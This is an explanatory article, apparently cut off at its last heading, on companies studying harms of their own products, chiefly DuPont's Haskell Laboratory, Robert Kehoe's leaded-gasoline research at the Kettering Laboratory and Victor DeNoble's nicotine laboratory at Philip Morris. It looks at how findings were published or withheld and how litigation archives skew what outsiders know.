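# Companies that study the harms of their own products, from leaded gasoline to AI

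## What company hazard research is and how outsiders learn of it

Hazard research is research by or for a company into harm that its own product or process may cause. Chemical makers dose rats with their compounds, drug makers count side effects in trials, social media companies survey their users, and AI developers employ safety teams to study how their models could cause harm and how to prevent it. A company has its product before anyone else does, and it usually has the production records and access to exposed workers, so its scientists can know of a harm years before outside researchers suspect it. Companies handle that knowledge very differently. Exxon let its climate scientists publish their results in scientific journals in 1983 and 1984, as Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015) reported for the news site InsideClimate News, while Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory in 1984.

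### Why companies study their own hazards

In the early 1930s the American chemical company DuPont found that an unusual number of its dye workers were developing bladder tumours, and that a chemical called beta-naphthylamine was connected with them, so in 1935 it opened the Haskell Laboratory to investigate such problems. According to SNAC's *Haskell Laboratory for Toxicology and Industrial Medicine*, an archival description of the laboratory's papers, the bladder cancers were its first project, and the dye works responded with new hygiene rules and moved most of the work with the chemical into one building. DuPont did not introduce a completely closed process, which kept the chemical away from the workers altogether, until 1951.

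DuPont's *Haskell's Mission*, a brochure from around 1980, lists other uses for the results. Engineers used them to design or alter plants, and managers used them to decide whether to make a compound at all. DuPont did many of the studies because the law required them. The laboratory had grown from nine employees to 226, and DuPont attributed the recent growth to government requirements and the longer studies that toxicologists had come to expect.

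DuPont did not name lawsuits as a reason, though it mentioned that laboratory staff worked with lawyers on product labels. The motive is still easy to infer, because a company that expects injured people to sue wants to know in advance what their experts will find and wants studies its own experts can cite.

Another of Exxon's motives was to anticipate new rules. Henry Shaw, who led Exxon's carbon dioxide work, wrote in 1978 that the company needed to assess what the greenhouse effect might do to its business. He wanted a team credible enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". Banerjee and colleagues found that Exxon's researchers also argued that unbiased science would get governments to listen to the company when they wrote climate laws.

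These motives probably affect how much a company publishes. A plant manager who wants to protect workers needs the results but has little need to publish them. A company that wants legislators to listen needs other scientists to respect its work, so it has a reason to publish even unfavourable findings. A company preparing for court has reason to publish whatever helps its defence and withhold the rest.

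### Where the research happens

Haskell is an example of the in-house laboratory. By about 1980 it was testing some 700 substances a year. Since 1935 its scientists had published over 200 articles and issued over 10,000 reports, or roughly one article for every fifty reports. Most of the reports were presumably routine tests that no journal would have wanted, so the ratio is a poor measure of concealment, but it gives an idea of how much a company can know about its chemicals that outsiders cannot look up. At the laboratory's dedication, Lammot du Pont, then the company's president, predicted that the sales department would ask why the laboratory was producing data that might make customers think the products unsafe.

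A company can instead pay a contract laboratory, which is an outside laboratory, often at a university, that does research for companies or trade groups. The company gains equipment and expertise it lacks, and perhaps a name the public trusts more than its own. The work's independence depends largely on sponsor review, the funder's right to see, change or stop a paper before publication. Kovarik's *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (2005) describes a strict version from the 1920s. General Motors had the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, test leaded gasoline exhaust on animals under a contract that gave the company control over the results and the timing of their release. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on poison gas and car exhaust, had refused an offer to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than its terms allowed.

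In a trade-association programme, several companies pool their money to study a hazard they share. DuPont and other firms set up the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology for this purpose. *Formaldehyde Science* (Putnam and Graham, 1993) describes the institute as funded mainly by a consortium of chemical companies. Its best-known early study exposed rats and mice to formaldehyde, a gas with many industrial uses. Groups of 240 rats breathed air containing 0, 2, 6 or 15 parts per million of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week.

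Within 16 months three of the rats had nasal tumours large enough to see with the naked eye. On 16 October 1979, before the study ended, representatives of the Formaldehyde Institute, an industry association, reported the results to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The regulator made them public the next day in *Chemical Industry Test Results Show Formaldehyde Has Caused Cancer In Lab Animals* (1979). The interim results appeared in the journal *Cancer Research* the following September as *Induction of squamous cell carcinomas of the rat nasal cavity* (1980). By then 36 rats at the highest dose had such tumours, and none at the lower doses did. The settings for this kind of research can overlap, since the institute had hired a contract laboratory, Battelle in Columbus, Ohio, to run the experiment, as CPSC noted when it convened a panel to review the data.

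Companies that share a finding can also agree to hold it back. ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry records, has posted a memo in which chemical executives discuss how much health data on the plastic polyvinyl chloride to show regulators. They worried that outsiders might see their approach so far as "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry". Undark's *In ToxicDocs.org, a Treasure Trove of Industry Secrets* describes a document from 1973, six years before the formaldehyde announcement, in which the industry debated whether withholding a medical study from the government would be illegal.

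### Four decisions inside the word "suppression"

When people say that a company suppressed its research, they may have any of four decisions in mind:

- whether to study the hazard
- whether to publish what the study found
- whether to change the product
- whether to tell authorities and the public the same thing

Suppose a company sells a spray that waterproofs boots. Its laboratory finds that the mist scars the lungs of rats, and a larger study funded by the company confirms the result. The company publishes both studies in a toxicology journal and sends copies to the regulator. But it keeps using the same solvent because the substitute costs more, and it still prints "safe for indoor use" on the can. This company has done well at studying the hazard and publishing the results but badly at changing the product, and it is telling its customers something different from what it tells the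 regulator.

Now suppose the company had published nothing but replaced the solvent within a year. People who buy the new cans are safe, but those with an old can in the garage don't know to throw it out, and rival firms keep using the same solvent. Judged only by what was published, this is clearly suppression, yet fewer people may end up with scarred lungs than in the first version.

By 1955 DuPont knew that ortho-toluidine, an ingredient in a chemical that keeps tyres from cracking, caused bladder cancer in laboratory animals, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *High bladder cancer rate shrouds New York plant* (2013). DuPont protected its own workers from ortho-toluidine but did not at that point warn the tyre maker Goodyear, which bought it from DuPont for almost four decades and whose workers also handled it. In a brochure from around 1980, DuPont wrote that it would notify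 affected employees, customers, government agencies, other producers and the media of its experience with employee health, "depending upon the circumstances".

A company that never tests its product for harm has no results to publish or withhold, and nobody will later find an incriminating report in its files. If courts and the press punish only the hiding of results, a company takes less risk by not running the test.

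### How the records became public

Most of what outsiders know about hazard research comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Discovery alone only gives the documents to the other side's lawyers, and many are never made public. The tobacco records became public because the states that sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s made publication a condition of settling. The UCSF Industry Documents Library, an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, describes how the records were released. Minnesota's 1998 settlement created two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England, that had to stay open to the public for ten years. The Master Settlement Agreement between the companies and 46 state attorneys general, also in 1998, required the companies to put their documents on websites as well. In 2006 federal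 judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by misleading the public about smoking, and after that ruling they had to keep releasing litigation documents on smoking and health until 2021.

The archive began with a leak. On 12 May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the university, received 1,381 internal documents, about 9,000 pages, from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. He gave them to the library, and the company sued unsuccessfully to have them removed. Glantz (2025) reports in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that the collection had grown to 24,182,266 documents by 29 May 2025. It now covers opioids, other drugs, chemicals, food and fossil fuels as well as tobacco. Some of its collections are tiny. The one behind *The Devil they Knew*, a study of what manufacturers knew about the long-lasting chemicals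 called PFAS, consists of 39 documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained in discovery.

Researchers at Columbia University and the City University of New York run ToxicDocs, a collection that concentrates on industrial poisons such as asbestos, lead and benzene. It takes documents from lawsuits and refuses leaked ones. Two of its founders, the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, have testified in more than 30 cases on behalf of people exposed to toxic substances, according to Columbia Public Health's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Industrial Toxins*. They therefore know the material unusually well, but it also means the collection grew largely around cases that plaintiffs' lawyers thought worth bringing.

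Outsiders can also learn of hazard research through regulators. A company may have a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell an authority about evidence of harm within a set time, and outsiders can then request the authority's files under freedom-of-information law. Outsiders can find some records without going through a court or a regulator. For their Exxon series, Banerjee and colleagues interviewed former employees and searched archives at two universities and a scientific society.

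### The selection problem

Legal discovery happens only in a lawsuit, and a lawsuit over a hazardous product usually requires someone the product has hurt. If a company finds a hazard early and removes it, nobody is injured or sues, so no lawyer asks for the files. The archives therefore over-represent companies that let the harm continue.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 companies each discover a hazard, and 80 fix it quietly while 20 hide it. Lawsuits later open the files of half the companies that hid the hazard and one in forty of those that fixed it. The archive then covers ten companies that hid a hazard and two that fixed one. A historian who counted them would conclude that 83 per cent of companies conceal the hazards they discover, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

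Nobody knows the real proportions, but the literature relies heavily on documents from lawsuits. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, searched for every health study up to April 2011 that used internal company documents and found 361. Of these, 97 per cent relied on documents from litigation and 90 per cent concerned tobacco. The company had cooperated in nine of the studies, about 2 per cent. For the chemical industry, Dong and Gagnon (2025), in *Unveiling chemical industry secrets*, found only 18 papers, 15 of which used litigation documents. Their review included only papers that examined how a company had covertly influenced science, regulation or some other part of public life, so it would have excluded a paper about a firm that found a hazard and dealt with it.

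For companies that did face lawsuits, the available records can instead understate what happened. Attorney-client privilege, the rule that confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice need not be disclosed in court, keeps many tobacco documents closed. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's files, notes that tobacco companies often claimed the privilege to avoid making documents public. The companies also destroyed records, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's joint lobbying bodies, treats its findings as conservative. The archives hold few documents from British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary because the plaintiffs never named it as a defendant. In *Projects Lolita, Cosmic, Scum, Virile Female, etc*, the historian Robert Proctor listed about 2,000 named tobacco projects, most of them new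 brands or variants. He guessed that the true number might exceed a hundred thousand, since historians hear only of projects that came up in litigation.

So the archives may make the companies in them look better than they were, and industry as a whole look worse than it is. They are good evidence of how a particular company hid a particular hazard, but very poor evidence of how often companies do so.

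Outsiders have trouble finding cases in which a company quietly fixed a hazard, even when the company wants to advertise them. Before 1980, DuPont had a brominated biphenyl that worked well as a flame retardant for synthetic fibres. DuPont's Haskell laboratory fed it to animals in a long-term study and recommended against using it, and the company dropped it. DuPont's brochure, the company's own account of its good conduct, covers the episode in two sentences and gives no date or data. A copy is now publicly available on ToxicDocs, and its pages carry the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on evidence.

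## Leaded gasoline and the Kettering Laboratory, 1924–1965

On 9 December 1921 engineers at General Motors' research laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, costing about a penny, would stop a gallon of gasoline from knocking, or burning too early in the engine. The US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, who ran the fuel research, replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had "no actual experimental data", according to Kovarik (2005). General Motors began selling leaded gasoline in February 1923. The next year it and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, later Ethyl Corporation, to market the additive. DuPont, which owned about a third of General Motors, was the additive's largest manufacturer.

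### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

Two men who handled the additive in Dayton died in April 1924, and others died at DuPont's New Jersey plant. That October, five workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery, also in New Jersey, died within a week. Some of the Bayway men became violent or suicidal, and some hallucinated winged insects and snatched at them. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and authority on lead poisoning, counted ten deaths between September 1923 and November 1924. Kovarik's figures for the three sites add up to at least 19.

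Kovarik found that four scientists had warned Midgley or his superior, Charles Kettering, of the danger of tetraethyl lead, and that one who had worked with it for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". These warnings make it hard to believe Campbell, a member of the Kettering Laboratory's staff, who wrote in a history of the laboratory, *The House That Robert A. Kehoe Built* (1966), that the researchers had not known of the danger beforehand.

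The men who died had handled the concentrated additive, while the public would breathe exhaust from gasoline that contained about one part additive in a thousand. On 31 October 1924 the Bureau of Mines released the animal study it had done for General Motors, and called the danger of lead building up in streets "seemingly remote". Hamilton objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

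New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts that a month earlier the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. At the conference Kettering said that no other additive could reduce knock for the bulk of the fuel supply. Hamilton told him that there were thousands of things better than lead. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock.

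The conference lasted one day and led to a committee of medical experts, which had until January to report. In a Public Health Service study of garage and filling-station workers, the committee found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning. It relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory to assess the public's exposure. In that test, 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. An engine may retain lead at first but cannot keep storing it, so the test understated what cars would emit in ordinary use. Independent measurements in the 1960s showed far more lead in the air than the committee had assumed.

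In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might still cause poisoning, and asked that the investigation continue. Campbell adds that the committee wanted the industry to pay for it. Ethyl resumed sales, and from 1930 to 1976 about 90 per cent of American gasoline contained lead.

### What the sponsors could do to a paper

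After the Dayton deaths, Midgley had hired Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, to treat the sick men and find out how the compound poisoned them. Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director in the spring of 1925 and spoke for the company at the conference. He kept his university post, and from 1930 he directed the university's new Kettering Laboratory, built with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. The laboratory did contract work for many firms, but Ethyl paid for about three quarters of the $1.4 million it spent on experiments from 1925 to 1946, according to Kehoe's April 1947 memorandum to Ethyl's executives.

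Kehoe did not think his two jobs conflicted. In a 1980 letter to a lawyer, written on Kettering Laboratory stationery, he said that he had never been "an ordinary employee" of Ethyl and had accepted its offer only because the university, to which he answered, agreed.

The terms of one funding agreement survive in full. Clarkson (1949), of DuPont's patents and contracts division, sent Kehoe a contract under which DuPont would pay up to $20,000 a year for studies of how people absorb lead. Its sponsor review worked like this:

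- The university had to send DuPont the manuscript of every public report and scientific paper before publication, "for criticism and suggestions".
- It had to keep secret any confidential information that DuPont supplied.
- It kept the right to publish everything it learned from its own observations.
- It had complete charge of planning the research and of its staff.

So DuPont could comment on a paper but not stop it, and the university did not have to accept the comments. This was much less control than General Motors had over the Bureau of Mines. DuPont could still influence the choice of research, because the two sides had to agree on what to study and either could end the contract on any 31 December with three months' notice. A laboratory that depends on such renewals has reason to avoid projects its sponsors dislike, but this is an inference from the terms and does not show that Kehoe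 turned any project down.

Ethyl, the larger sponsor, may have had different terms. The Nation concluded in its history of leaded gasoline that the industry had funded and controlled all the health research for more than four decades. The DuPont contract is better evidence of the funding than of the control. Campbell wrote that the staff decided what to publish, and that the laboratory treated its sponsors as a physician treats a patient, a comparison that made the company the patient rather than the people who breathed the exhaust.

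### Lead balance and the natural body

Kehoe wanted to know what happens to lead in the body. His volunteers ate or breathed known amounts of it for months, sometimes years, while his staff measured how much they excreted. The difference between intake and excretion is the lead balance. If a volunteer takes in 0.5 milligrams a day and excretes 0.4, the body gains 0.1 milligrams a day. Kehoe held that excretion eventually catches up with intake, and that at this equilibrium the body stops accumulating lead.

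He concluded that absorbing lead was natural, that the body could cope with it, that lead below a certain threshold was harmless, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a physician could expect to notice symptoms. Those figures remained the criteria for diagnosing lead poisoning until 1980.

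The balance experiments could not support the claim of harmlessness because they could show only that a body had stopped accumulating lead, not that the lead already in it was doing no damage. Lead can lower a child's IQ without causing signs a physician would see in an examination. Kehoe's safe figure for lead in food came from healthy adults, and in 1946 the study of that threshold had a single subject.

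To show that lead in the body was natural, Kehoe also needed to study people whom industry had not exposed to it. He compared men who handled leaded gasoline with men who handled unleaded gasoline. This was a reasonable way to measure the extra risk of the job, but both groups ate the same food and breathed the same city air. He also studied remote farming villages in Mexico, where he measured lead in the soil, the water, the villagers' blood and their cooking pots. Traditional Mexican pots often have a lead glaze that dissolves into food, so the villagers may well have taken in industrial lead too, though from a much older industry. Neither comparison could show how much lead the human body contained before people began smelting it.

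In private, Kehoe was less sure that the public was far below the threshold. In the 1947 memorandum, he told Ethyl's executives that a healthy adult could safely take in about half a milligram of lead a day with food. The average American already took in 0.3 milligrams from food and drink, and some people inhaled about another 0.1. He did not simply add the two figures, since he had not yet studied the effects of inhaled lead, but he wrote of "the narrowness of the present margin of safety". He was asking Ethyl for money at the time, so he had reason to stress how much remained to be learned, but he still gave the executives a more worrying account than the public received.

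### Why the burden of proof mattered

Kehoe also told the executives that the industry would have to adopt additional safeguards "if and when" there was reasonably acceptable evidence of danger to the public. Until then leaded gasoline would stay on sale. Frank Howard of Standard Oil had taken the same position at the 1925 conference, where he called the additive "a gift from heaven" and refused to give it up over a possible hazard.

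This rule has some merit. Nobody can prove that a chemical is harmless in every circumstance, and a government that banned products on suspicion would ban many useful ones. The 1926 committee had looked for obvious poisoning among garage workers and found none.

But the rule makes delay profitable. Suppose it takes ten years of research to show that an additive harms children. If the additive stays on sale in the meantime, its maker collects ten years of revenue and has no reason to hurry. If sales had to wait for the results, the company would press its scientists to finish sooner. Whoever runs the research also chooses which harms to look for, and a harm nobody has looked for cannot trigger safeguards.

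Kehoe saw some of these advantages. He planned to spread the work on inhaled lead over several years, partly to keep the annual cost down, and wrote that it would then "not assume the character of urgency". If there was danger, his laboratory would be the first to know, and it would advise Ethyl fully. Public health authorities would be "bound to come" to the laboratory for information, which he thought could matter a good deal if anyone proposed misguided measures against the industry.

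### The case for Kehoe

According to Campbell, the laboratory had produced 635 publications and around 700 reports to sponsors by July 1965. That is nearly one publication per report, whereas DuPont's Haskell Laboratory published roughly one article for every fifty reports. The two laboratories may have counted reports differently, but Kehoe clearly did not run a secret operation. In 1947 he criticised companies' plans for private toxicology laboratories, partly because such laboratories rarely published their results.

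He also made the additive much safer to handle. The original plan was to supply it in small cans to service stations, where attendants would mix it into the gasoline. Ethyl instead sold it only to refiners, on Kehoe's advice. *Tetraethyl Lead*, an account Kehoe wrote more than thirty years after the first deaths, describes how Ethyl's contracts made refiners build mixing equipment to its design and let its medical staff supervise the workers. He reported that nobody in the United States or Canada had ever been poisoned while mixing the additive into gasoline, but he acknowledged a number of serious casualties from cleaning storage tanks, especially at military sites.

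His laboratory sometimes gave its sponsor unwelcome advice. In the 1930s it judged that tetramethyl lead, a more volatile relative of the additive, was probably too risky to sell, and Ethyl dropped the idea. When an oil company revived it in 1959, the laboratory first tested the whole operation on a small scale in San Francisco, then monitored workers in California, and found no hazard.

In *On the Steps by Which Tetramethyllead Came to Be Introduced* (1967), Kehoe described an informal agreement that Cumming made with Ethyl's president in the 1920s. Ethyl would pay for the health research, tell the Public Health Service everything it learned, and follow the Service's advice. By Kehoe's account, the company kept its word. But around 1959 the Service's lawyers concluded that it had no legal authority to regulate the industry in this way, and from then on the companies informed the Service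 voluntarily and made their own decisions. Kehoe carried the information between them. He advised the industry throughout, and for part of that time he was also a paid or appointed consultant to the Service.

This evidence comes mostly from Kehoe and his colleagues, and outsiders can check only some of it. Kovarik noted in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994) that no public archive held Ethyl's board minutes or the early reports on workers' health.

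### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the uranium in meteorites, which decays into lead. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept spoiling his measurements. Once he had learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead.

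In 1965, Clair Patterson wrote in *Archives of Environmental Health* that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He argued that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and that no evidence supported Kehoe's threshold. If Patterson was right about natural levels, Kehoe's research had shown only that lead was common.

Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish the argument in the open. The two men were the main witnesses at Edmund Muskie's Senate hearings on lead the following summer. Kehoe testified that his research had given definitive results and that leaded gasoline did not threaten public health. Patterson attacked the health agencies for working with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. Kovarik reports that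 Patterson lost research funding over his stand and nearly lost his job, after oil-industry members of a university board pressured his dean. Patterson's later work on polar ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that far more lead had reached the environment since industrialisation.

Patterson's findings helped to change policy, as did the catalytic converter, a device that cleans car exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, so carmakers in the 1970s needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also began to restrict lead on health grounds, and a court upheld its rules in 1976. According to Kovarik, leaded gasoline was off the American market by 1986. The Nation reported that the average American's blood lead then fell by more than 75 per cent.

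During the forty years between the two challenges, Kehoe and his sponsors controlled almost the whole field. One Public Health Service official called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for a single small group to do all the work on a subject. Concealment explains little of this period, since Kehoe published his results and recommended publishing his strongest critic. But with only one laboratory, a mistaken assumption could stand for decades in published papers. If there had been several independent laboratories, one of them could have repeated the balance experiments with more sensitive tests, or asked whether the Mexican villagers were really unexposed. A company that hid a bad result would also have risked a rival laboratory publishing it.

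Independent experts were still scarce after Kehoe's career ended. When the EPA was preparing its first rules, it commissioned an assessment of airborne lead from the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science. Several of the panel's members, consultants and contributors had worked for or taken money from the oil and lead-additive industries, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The EPA did not rely on the report for its own health assessment, but the lead industry cited it as proof that leaded gasoline was safe.

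## Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory, 1980–1984

Kehoe's results mostly suited Ethyl, so the company had little reason to keep them out of print. In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris set up a laboratory whose results went against its interests. William Dunn managed psychological research at the company's centre in Richmond, Virginia. He telephoned Victor DeNoble, a University of Minnesota psychologist who studied how drugs affect animals, and invited him to test substitutes for nicotine.

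Most of what outsiders know about the laboratory comes from DeNoble. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* is the sworn account he gave as a government witness in United States v. Philip Morris, the racketeering case that led to Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling. His own reports, the company's letters and the editor of a scientific journal confirm many of the main points, but for several of the conversations the evidence is largely his memory of events about twenty years earlier.

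### A nicotine that spared the heart

Philip Morris's scientists believed that people smoke mainly because nicotine is rewarding to the brain. Nicotine also speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure. The company's chemists were looking for an analogue, a molecule slightly different from nicotine, that would still reward the brain without affecting the heart and blood vessels. Philip Morris could then replace the nicotine in tobacco with the analogue and sell a safer cigarette that smokers would still want. DeNoble took the job because he thought the work could help the public.

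The company also had a commercial reason, since it lost customers when smokers died, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* pointed out in 1994. The same article gave official estimates that cardiovascular disease caused 43 per cent of American smoking deaths in 1990. Cancer and chronic lung disease caused nearly all the rest, so even a perfect analogue would not have prevented more than half of the deaths.

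The chemists made several hundred analogues. Leo Abood, a consultant at the University of Rochester, tested promising ones on guinea-pig intestine, which contracts in response to compounds likely to affect the heart and blood vessels. If an analogue passed, DeNoble's group tested whether rats responded to it as they did to nicotine. One compound, 2'-methylnicotine, stood out. DeNoble remembered that rats worked for it as they did for nicotine, but he could not find that result in his old reports. In an August 1981 progress report, he had described the experiment as still under way.

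The work was secret even inside the company. Staff brought the rats in at night or very early in the morning, and for about two years DeNoble's managers forbade him to discuss the research with colleagues outside the project.

### What the rats did

To judge an analogue, DeNoble needed a reliable measure of how rewarding nicotine itself was. He used self-administration, a method from 1962 that the federal National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) also used to test whether a drug was likely to be abused.

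His team operated on each rat so that a pump could send a solution into a vein, then put the rat in a chamber with two levers. One lever made the pump deliver nicotine, and the other did nothing, so the team could tell whether a rat was working for the drug or was just restless. If a rat presses the drug lever more and more often and keeps it up, psychologists call the drug a reinforcer.

At least three earlier publications had described rats taking nicotine, but those researchers had used food to get the rats to press the lever, so it was hard to tell whether the rats were working for food or nicotine. DeNoble used no food and delivered each dose over three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13, and his rats pressed the lever for nicotine alone.

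When the team reduced the dose per press, the rats pressed more often. If they had been pressing only because nicotine made them more active, they should have pressed less. The team also tested where nicotine was acting. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not take nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain, kept taking it. DeNoble concluded that the rats were pressing for nicotine's effects on their brains. He used about 18 rats and compared each one with itself under different conditions, which makes a small group more informative.

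These findings do not prove that smokers are addicted. Nicotine was a weak reinforcer, and rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. But alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so this result is poor evidence of how addictive nicotine is in people. DeNoble testified that he had designed the experiment to improve the test and locate the effect, and that self-administration is one sign of an addictive drug but not enough on its own to show that a drug is addictive. He had explained this to senior managers in memos at the time.

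His colleague Paul Mele looked for another sign, tolerance. Mele injected rats with nicotine over several days while they pressed a lever for food. The drug disrupted their performance at first, but the same dose gradually disrupted it less, and it took larger doses to produce the original effect.

The two men also stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, and saw no change in the rats' behaviour. This was evidence against physical dependence, which scientists then considered a classic feature of addiction. The test was fairly coarse, since a smoker who has just quit may also work normally while craving a cigarette.

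In late 1981 the laboratory began to study acetaldehyde, which is also found in smoke. Rats pressed a lever for nicotine and acetaldehyde together more than their separate effects would predict. Executives from New York heard about this in January 1982 and, according to DeNoble, discussed a product that would use the best ratio and go on sale first in South America. They asked him to find the ratio, and his preliminary answer was about one to one. A colleague then calculated how well the two chemicals predicted the sales of existing brands. DeNoble remembered an accuracy above 80 per cent, while notes of the meeting recorded 96 per cent. The laboratory had been set up to make smoking safer, but the managers' interest shows that its research could also be used to make smoking more rewarding. DeNoble did not know whether Philip Morris ever used the finding in a cigarette.

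Philip Morris decided study by study what could appear in print:

| Study | Result | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine placed in the brain | Rats collapsed in a characteristic way | Published in 1981 |
| Site of that effect | The vestibular nucleus, which affects balance | Company refused; DeNoble published in 1986 |
| Self-administration | Rats worked for nicotine | Company approved, then ordered withdrawal |
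| Tolerance | Nicotine's effect shrank with repeated doses | Company refused; DeNoble and Mele presented it in 1986 |
| Stopping nicotine | No change in behaviour | Company encouraged publication |
| Nicotine with acetaldehyde | Stronger together than the sum of the two | Company kept it confidential |

DeNoble said the study of stopping nicotine was the only one his managers encouraged him to publish. In recommending him for promotion in March 1983, his manager Jim Charles called its result the "most important for PM and the industry".

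### The paper of 1983

At Philip Morris, a scientist's paper went for review to the scientist's immediate manager, then to the research directors, and then to the legal department in New York. DeNoble submitted the self-administration paper for review in the autumn of 1982 and got permission in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and scheduled it for September. In July, Charles and the research director, Thomas Osdene, told DeNoble to withdraw it. DeNoble thought Charles had said the work was sensitive and that the New York office considered the timing wrong.

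By then the company's lawyers knew the research well. Several had come to the laboratory early in 1983 and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. DeNoble's managers told him that the industry was under threat of litigation.

On 27 July 1983 Patrick Sirridge, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote to a lawyer at Philip Morris about nicotine research. In a draft quoted in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, he explained that the industry treated tolerance as a classic criterion of addiction and maintained that nobody had demonstrated it for nicotine. DeNoble and Mele were now demonstrating it in a Philip Morris laboratory. MUSC's *1980*, part of an online exhibit on tobacco marketing, dates the letter and quotes its conclusion that "performing and publishing" such research seemed "ill advised from a litigation point of view". The lawyers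 had noticed that the rats showed no sign of physical dependence but still found the overall results "extremely unfavorable".

Sirridge objected to doing the research as well as publishing it. If the company had merely withdrawn the papers, the results would have stayed in its files, where an opposing lawyer could obtain them through discovery.

Five days after the letter, on 1 August, Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris and two other companies in New Jersey. The Los Angeles Times dated the order to withdraw the paper to August, after the suit, rather than July. In either case, the letter or the lawsuit alone need not explain the order, because the lawyers had been preparing for months. The scientific managers were still pleased with DeNoble, and his promotion took effect the day Cipollone sued.

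### Executives visit, and the laboratory closes

DeNoble also presented his work at the company's headquarters in New York. He remembered a single question, from the senior executive Ross Millhiser, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". DeNoble testified that the meeting took place in late 1982, but the Los Angeles Times dated it to June 1983. If he was right, Philip Morris approved the paper only weeks after the meeting, so the executives' alarm cannot have been decisive at that point. If the newspaper was right, the order to withdraw the paper came within a month or two of the meeting.

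In September 1983 DeNoble's managers discussed moving the acetaldehyde work to the company's laboratory in Switzerland or to a university. They also suggested dismissing DeNoble and Mele and rehiring them as an independent contract laboratory. DeNoble said the managers were worried that outsiders would misinterpret the work if it became known. The managers carried out none of these plans.

That November, Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble believed to be the president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats press for nicotine. When Pollack asked whether this meant that nicotine was addictive, the company lawyer Fred Newman told DeNoble not to answer. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same procedure to demonstrate addiction. DeNoble replied that NIDA would use exactly this procedure to show that a drug was liable to be abused. By DeNoble's account, Newman said, "Dammit,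 you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" and nearly dragged Pollack out.

The laboratory ran for another eight months after the legal advice, although MUSC puts the closure within days of it. In January 1984 managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory. On 5 April Charles praised DeNoble's work and then ordered him to switch off the equipment, stop the experiments and kill the animals. When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

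The sources do not explain what changed between January and April. DeNoble testified that the company told him the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. The Los Angeles Times had earlier reported that Charles presented the closure as strictly a business decision. The company kept DeNoble and Mele on the payroll while they looked for other jobs.

### The second withdrawal

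DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In March 1985 he asked Osdene for permission to publish, and in May Osdene refused. Early in 1986 DeNoble and Mele sent *Psychopharmacology* two papers anyway, one on self-administration and one on where nicotine acts in the brain. DeNoble accepted that companies may hold back research to protect a patent or a new product, but he thought Philip Morris was holding back this research because it disliked the results.

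That April the two men presented the tolerance study at a scientific meeting in St. Louis, and Eric Taussig, a company lawyer, wrote that they had broken their agreement. They spoke at another meeting in August, where Philip Morris sent a former colleague to photograph them, according to the Los Angeles Times. Taussig wrote again, threatening action over any further breach. When DeNoble phoned to tell him about the two papers, Taussig was furious. The brain paper had already gone to press, but the self-administration paper had not, so DeNoble withdrew it for the second time. It was still unpublished when he testified.

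### Philip Morris's reply

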